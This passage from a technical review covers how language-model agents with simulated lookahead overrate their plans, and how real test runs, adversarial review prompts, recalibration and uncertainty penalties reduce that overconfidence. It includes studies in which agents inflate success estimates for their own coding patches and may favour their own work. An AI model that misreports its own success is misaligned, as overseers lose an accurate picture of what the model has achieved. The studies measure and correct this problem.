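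Testing the top-rated proposals measures this error directly. In the earlier example of ten equally good plans with a noise of 0.1, the winner's estimate was too high by 0.15 on average, while a plan picked at random had an average error of zero. Running random plans would therefore suggest that the simulator was unbiased, even though any plan the agent chose would probably do worse than estimated. An overrated proposal at the bottom of the ranking does little harm because the agent is unlikely to choose it. The agent would choose one at the top, and running it replaces its estimate with a measurement and gives the simulator evidence that similar proposals may be overrated. The test has to be repeated, since the next proposal to reach the top may be overrated too. Like the other methods, it is unlikely to find good proposals that the simulator underrates.

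Lin's group compared three ways to choose the second 100 real runs. The gains are average reductions in the error of the trained models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, on tasks that the proposer had not trained on:

| Source of the second 100 real runs | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Random extra records, added before training | 14.76 |
| Random proposals by the current proposer | 10.84 |
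| Top-rated proposals by the current proposer | 17.06 |

The top-rated proposals gave the best result, as the theory predicts, but random proposals from the current proposer did worse than random records added before training, which the theory doesn't predict. The researchers suggest that random selection can add misleading records. Variation between training runs might also explain part of these differences.

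The measurements of prediction error are more direct. The researchers extended the training and compared LM2LM with a version in which GPT-6-Sol kept only its first 100 records. Without updates, the average predicted reward exceeded the real one by about 2.0 at step 96, on a scale from −6 to 6. With updates, the excess was 0.85 at that point and 0.17 at step 128, after a fourth round of real runs. Without updates, the share of proposal pairs ranked correctly also fell from 72% early in training to 37%, which is worse than chance, while with updates it stayed at 61% or above. To check whether the updated version simply had easier proposals to rank, the researchers scored the same proposals with both sets of records at step 96. With the updated records, 61% of pairs were ranked correctly, compared with 46% with the original ones.

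In one case, GPT-6-Sol predicted a reward of 0.7 to 1.25 for a change to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights, for NanoChat, a family of small models. The real reward was −1.46. Without updates, this change rose from 30% to 79% of the proposals for NanoChat by step 64. In LM2LM, the first round of real runs exposed the mistake, and the change's share of proposals fell to 8%.

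LM2LM's data cost about $40,100 with 200 real runs. GPT-6-Sol's own proposals had an average gain of 6.51 with no real results in its prompt and 6.15 with 300. Collecting those 300 results cost about $60,000. Of LM2LM's proposals for conventional language models, 39% made the trained model worse.

LM2LM uses the simulator to train a proposer, which doesn't look ahead once trained. An agent that does look ahead could apply the same rule by first running its top-rated plan in a copy of the environment. For the file move, a copy of the folder with the same permissions would be enough to reveal the refusal. Live websites usually have no such copy, so the agent might have to settle for a check on the real site that changes nothing.

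### Which errors the studies counted

Of these experiments, only the one by Lin's group tracks the signed error of predictions as the agent's choices change. Gecko's judge test reports false successes and false failures separately, but only for whole attempts, so it can't show which simulated responses were too optimistic. MLE-World's results, broken down by real outcome, give only an upper limit on false successes because they count missed crashes and misidentified crashes together.

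Song and Cai, the WorldEvolver group, and Holt and colleagues report only prediction accuracy, task success or reward, so their gains could come from fewer false successes, fewer false failures or better descriptions of results that were never in doubt. For the actions its agents took, the WorldEvolver group could distinguish these explanations without new runs. Its program already compares each prediction with the real response, so the group would only have to label whether each action worked and whether the simulator had predicted that it would.

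## Experiments with adversarial prompts, pessimistic scoring and recalibration

When an agent can't get the real runs that grounding requires, it can still look for failures before estimating success, lower the scores of plans with uncertain outcomes, or correct its estimates with a formula fitted to past results. The most detailed evidence on looking for failures comes from coding agents that forecast whether their own work would succeed.

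### Forecasts by coding agents

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and the benchmark's tests established which patches worked. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it, and it made its estimate at one of these points:

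- Before the work, it had only the task description and the existing code.
- During the work, it also had the record of the attempt so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it had the finished patch, already applied to the code.
- In an adversarial version of the last condition, it had the same information, but its prompt was to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving an estimate.

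| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after the work, adversarial prompt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the work, adversarial prompt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

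Every average in the table is at least 20 points too high. Across all models and conditions, 62% of failed attempts had an estimate of 70% or more, but only 11% of successful attempts had an estimate below 30%. The adversarial prompt cut the share of failed attempts with an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%.

In one task, the agent had to make a library website's search return an additional identifier. Its patch, which failed, added one line to the list of fields that the search fetches. The standard reviewer gave the patch 85%, while the adversarial reviewer gave it 25% after finding that a later function, which assembles the response, would still leave the field out.

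Seeing a finished patch can also hide how hard a task is. Before working on a change to a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of a setting. The estimate rose to 82% once there was a plausible patch to read, but that patch failed too. Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models. However, the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (for GPT, 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after), so this difference is only suggestive.

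During the work, average estimates fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which left Claude's estimate 10 points too low. Estimates fell about as much on attempts that later succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop was mostly uninformative. Barkan and colleagues had instead found that the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. The difference might arise because Barkan's models rated their own ongoing attempts, while Kaddour's estimates came from a separate agent prompted to consider signs of confusion.

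### Extra information or lower estimates

When most patches fail, subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate improves calibration without adding any information about which patches work. To find out whether the adversarial prompt did more than that, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much it lowered the estimates for working and failing patches.

| Model | Drop on patches that worked | Drop on patches that failed | p-value of the difference |
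|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the drop was nearly uniform and the AUROC did not improve, so the prompt seems only to have made the model more cautious. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger on failures, as would happen if the reviewers were finding real bugs. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the sample contained only 22 working patches by Gemini and 27 by Claude. If the true differences are as large as the measured ones, detecting them with the usual 80% power would take roughly 270 tasks for Claude and 440 for Gemini.

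Warning a model about optimism lowers its estimates less than asking it to search for specific flaws. The warning in *OptimismBench* lowered GPT-5.4's estimates by under 4 points, while the adversarial prompt lowered the three models' averages by 12 to 15, although the tasks have little in common. Adversarial reviews averaged 23.4 steps and $0.52, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for standard reviews.

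### Self-preference and combined forecasts

Each reviewer in the main experiment judged patches written by the same model, so a preference for familiar work could have inflated the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches as well as their own.

| Reviewer | Mean estimate for GPT's patches | Mean estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
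| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

The paper concludes that GPT favoured its own patches by 23 points and Gemini favoured GPT's by 19. Because the estimates were too high in all four cases, it rules out self-preference as the main cause of overconfidence. The table also fits the simpler explanation that GPT's patches were better. In the full sample, they succeeded 13 points more often. If both reviewers saw the same patches, the average estimate was 73% for a reviewer's own work and 71% for the other model's. The test gives little sign of self-preference, but with 25 tasks and no Claude, it could easily miss a moderate preference.

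The researchers also combined the forecasts made before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, compared with the forecast made after the work. Gemini's calibration error barely changed. Some improvement is expected because when nearly all estimates are too high, the lower of any two will usually be closer to the truth. Taking the lower forecast did not improve ranking; AUROC was 0.57 for GPT and 0.54 for Claude. Taking the higher forecast gave these two models their best AUROC (0.68 and 0.65) but their worst calibration. The lower forecast is therefore reasonable to use when deciding whether to accept a patch, but it might work poorly for choosing between patches.

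These forecasts were about tasks the agent had not started, attempts in progress or existing patches. None were about simulated tool responses inside lookahead. A patch reviewer resembles the scorer in a lookahead agent, since both judge something they can't run, but the reviewer had real code to find bugs in. A scorer has only the simulator's text, which may stay consistent after a false step, like the simulated ALFWorld run that continued from an impossible "put" command. The improvement from 72% to 45% therefore might not carry over to lookahead.

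### Recalibration after the fact

If an estimator is too high by a similar amount every time, the simplest remedy is to correct its output. Platt scaling, a standard method, replaces an estimate x with

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + b)))

where a and b are the values that best fit a set of past estimates and outcomes. With GPT's standard reviews, this brought the calibration error down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial prompt. Kaddour and colleagues take this as confirmation that the prompt gave GPT nothing that recalibration couldn't. That is probably right, but 0.01 is suspiciously low. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would move the success rate by about 5 points, so they may have fitted the formula to the same forecasts that they scored.

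As long as a is positive, recalibration also leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so an agent choosing among several patches would still pick the same one. GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58, which is so low that the corrected estimates must all lie fairly close to 35%. An agent that needs an 80% chance before it acts would then stop and ask for help, which is usually correct on these tasks. A formula fitted to tasks where 35% of patches work would give estimates that are far too low on tasks where 80% do.

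The 2026 paper *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* reports more favourable results on discrimination. It tested three ways of eliciting confidence from agents. All three produced overconfident scores, but the scores were still useful for ranking cases. The researchers recommend recalibrating the scores before using them as probabilities. They suspect that a model that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticizing it.

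Fitting a separate correction for each kind of action can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose the simulator gives the file move a 95% chance of success and gives asking the owner for access 80%. If past moves into unfamiliar folders worked only 40% of the time when the simulator estimated 95%, and past requests worked 75% of the time, the corrected estimates favor asking. This correction requires enough real outcomes for each kind of action, and a rare kind may have none. In tests on tool calls, a rule by Zhu and colleagues that subtracted an error margin calibrated on real outcomes reached about 92% task success, against about 76% for a rule that relied on the world model's own risk signal.

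A model can also learn to state better probabilities. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent with rewards that compare its stated confidence with the outcome of its run. The rewards are based on proper scoring rules, which give the best average score for stating the true probability. With the Brier score, for example, an agent that states q when the true probability is p has an average penalty of (p − q)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q = p. Training can in principle improve how well the estimates rank runs by risk, as well as their overall level, because the model may learn which features of a run precede failure.

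Another method has the agent check part of its answer before giving an estimate. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent lists the claims its draft depends on, rates each one, and rechecks the lowest-rated claim before submitting. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this reduced overconfidence by 11 to 21 points across four models and also raised accuracy. The higher accuracy explains part of the reduction, so the method did more than lower confidence uniformly. On coding tasks without a user, however, most of the benefit came from saving checkpoints and reviewing the work.

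### Simulators that look for failures

Adversarial simulation uses prompting or training to make the simulator describe how an action could fail before the agent commits to it. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested a version of this on 100 cooking tasks. Six models wrote complete plans for a simulated kitchen, and a program checked each plan against hand-checked rules. The program recorded immediate failures, where an action is impossible, and latent failures, where every action works but the result is bad. A typical latent failure is cutting raw chicken and then salad vegetables on the same unwashed board.

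In the prompt that they call counterfactual foresight simulation, the model predicts the state change from each action, checks for violated preconditions or hazards, and revises the action if it finds any. These are the results for all six models:

| Model | Plans with a failure, plain prompt | Plans with a failure, foresight | Latent failures per plan, plain prompt | Latent failures per plan, foresight |
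|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 46% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 48% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 76% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 74% | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 99% | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 1.09 | 0.92 |

The two strongest models improved greatly, but the two smallest open models still failed on almost every task. Lu and colleagues report an improvement for every model and type of failure. The number of failures per plan fell in every case, but the share of Gemini's plans with at least one immediate failure rose from 66% to 75%, and the share of Qwen's plans with at least one irreversible failure rose from 34% to 37%.

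They also tested the two halves of the prompt separately with GPT-5.4:

| Prompt | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Predict state changes only | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check for hazards only | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Predicting what each action does prevented many impossible actions but no latent failures, while looking for hazards halved the latent failures. This is the best evidence here that a simulation needs to search explicitly for hazards, because an accurate account of each step can still omit later problems. Real feedback did not help with latent failures either. A ReAct agent that received the program's response after every step had 0.06 immediate failures per plan but 1.98 latent ones, since a contaminated board produces no error message.

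The kitchen study counted failures in plans, so it doesn't show how often the models wrongly predicted a hazard and dropped a good action. Each model also wrote a single plan, without comparing candidates.

*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* trains a simulator, PAWM, to predict only failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes an action, and PAWM either lets it pass or describes the failure it predicts and how to avoid it. After a warning, Claude can revise the action or keep it. The researchers first tried a simulator that commented on every step. In a sample of its comments, 77% of those that changed Claude's action predicted a failure or lack of progress, compared with 29% of those that didn't.

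The training data came from running the agent three times on each task. Another model compared successful and failed runs of the same task, marked the steps where the failed run went wrong, and wrote a warning for each step. PAWM was then trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for task success.

| Agent | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 54.6% | 72.7% |
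| With a similar solved task in its prompt | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| With predictions of the next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| With PAWM, before reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| With PAWM, after reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 80.4% |

PAWM's final gains are large, but before reinforcement learning it was hardly better than showing the agent a solved example. Its warnings also include advice, so some of the gain may come from knowledge of the environment rather than attention to failure. The paper does not report how often the warnings are false.

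The frequency of warnings did affect success. Most steps in the training data had no warning, and a model trained on the unadjusted data warned at only 3% of steps in ScienceWorld. With that model, the agent succeeded 67.2% of the time. Success was highest, at 72.3%, when PAWM warned at 26% of steps, and fell to 69.9% when it warned at 47%. On WebArena-Lite, the agent succeeded 75.0% of the time with warnings at 31% of steps, but with warnings at 15% or 39% of steps it did slightly worse than with none. Repeated runs typically differed by one to two points, so these results give only a rough estimate of the best warning rate.

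To avoid excessive warnings, the prompt in *PreFlect* (2026) limits a reviewer to reporting two errors, and only those that would make the agent's plan fail. The reviewer checks the plan against a list of known error types before the agent acts, then revises the plan. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* trains a robot's control program on the failed runs that its world model generates, so that the program doesn't overfit to optimistic predictions.

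None of these experiments measured false successes and false failures on the same predicted tool responses with and without an adversarial prompt. For the file move, such a prompt would make the simulator write out both a refusal and a success and give each a probability, but the simulator would still have no information about the folder. The main benefit might be that a written refusal gives the agent a specific reason to list the folder's permissions first.

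### Pessimistic scoring

Offline reinforcement learning faced a similar problem before language-model agents did. It trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, with no new trials. If the policy practises inside a model learned from those records, it tends to find actions that the model wrongly rates as profitable. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward,

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

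where r̂ is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u is the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO-style methods usually estimate u by training several models on the same records and measuring how much they disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains. *MOReL* (2020) draws a sharper line. It sorts state–action pairs into known and unknown, and an unknown pair leads to a halting state with a reward of −κ. In its practical version, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a pair is known if no two models disagree by more than a threshold, and known pairs have no penalty at all.

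*MOPO* proves that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where u is small. The proof assumes that u is at least as large as the model's real error.

A lookahead agent could copy this by simulating each plan five times and scoring it as the mean payoff minus λ times the standard deviation. Here are two separate choices with λ = 0.5:

| Choice and plan | Payoff if it works | Simulated successes | Mean | Standard deviation | Score | Real average payoff |
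|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: risky plan | 1.5 | 4 of 5 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1: reliable plan | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2: move the file into archive | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2: ask for access, then move it | 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the first choice, the penalty stops the agent from picking the risky plan, which has the higher simulated mean. In the second, all five simulations wrongly show the file arriving, so the standard deviation is zero and the move receives no penalty. The agent therefore picks the move, which is impossible, for any positive λ. The penalty makes things worse, because it widens the move's lead from 0.2 to 0.4.

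More simulations would not solve this. If a simulator shows success with probability q, the standard deviation approaches √(q(1 − q)), which is largest at q = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as q approaches 1. A simulator that shows the impossible move working 90% of the time would get a penalty of 0.15, while an accurate simulation of a plan that works 70% of the time would get 0.23. Taking the worst of the five outcomes also fails when all five are successes. MOPO's proof doesn't apply here, because u is zero but the real error is 1.

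Repeated simulations by one language model also show only how much its output varies, which is a narrower measure than disagreement between separately trained models, because one model can give the same wrong answer every time. Using several different models would be closer to the original method, but their errors may coincide too. When asked before starting work, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When asked after the work with the adversarial prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those, although the timing differed as well as the prompt.

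*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found a related problem in world models for navigation and robot control that predict compressed internal states instead of text. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, sampled new ones around them and repeated this 30 times. The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. On some problems, a plan from an earlier round succeeded but the final plan failed. None of the scores they tried reliably separated failing plans from successful ones, so a penalty based on such scores would do little to prevent these failures.

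### The price of pessimism

Penalizing uncertainty also makes the agent reject good plans. Suppose the agent simulates each plan five times, with a payoff of 1 for success and the same λ of 0.5, and acts only if the plan's score is above 0.7. A plan then needs four simulated successes without the penalty and all five with it.

| Plan | Real chance of success | Simulated chance of success | Approved without penalty | Approved with penalty |
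|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan, accurate simulator | 90% | 90% | 92% | 59% |
| Weak plan, accurate simulator | 50% | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| File move, optimistic simulator | 0% | 90% | 92% | 59% |

The penalty nearly eliminates the weak plan, but it also rejects the good plan 41% of the time. Like any rule that uses only the simulated outcomes, it treats the good plan and the impossible file move identically.

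Offline reinforcement learning has the same trade-off. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to match the expert behaviour in its training records. An agent that rejects a good action also gets no feedback that would reveal the mistake, so a penalty that is too strong can go unnoticed for a long time.

Extra simulations add model calls to every decision. Huang and colleagues' lookahead planner makes K + 2 calls per step: one to propose K actions, one to predict the result of each, and one to choose. With five candidates, this is seven times as many calls as a ReAct agent makes, and simulating each candidate five times would take 27 calls. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on problems of 2 to 30 actions and found that the most expensive strategies cost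 up to 20 to 30 times more without raising average success. The most frequent failure was ignoring preconditions, and agents that could inspect the state often acted without doing so. The paper recommends a validator, a program that blocks actions whose preconditions don't hold. For the file move, the validator would check the folder's permissions, which takes one command.

When failures have minor consequences and can be reversed, it can be better to give uncertain candidates a bonus than a penalty. Such a bonus helped the program-writing agent of Ko and colleagues.
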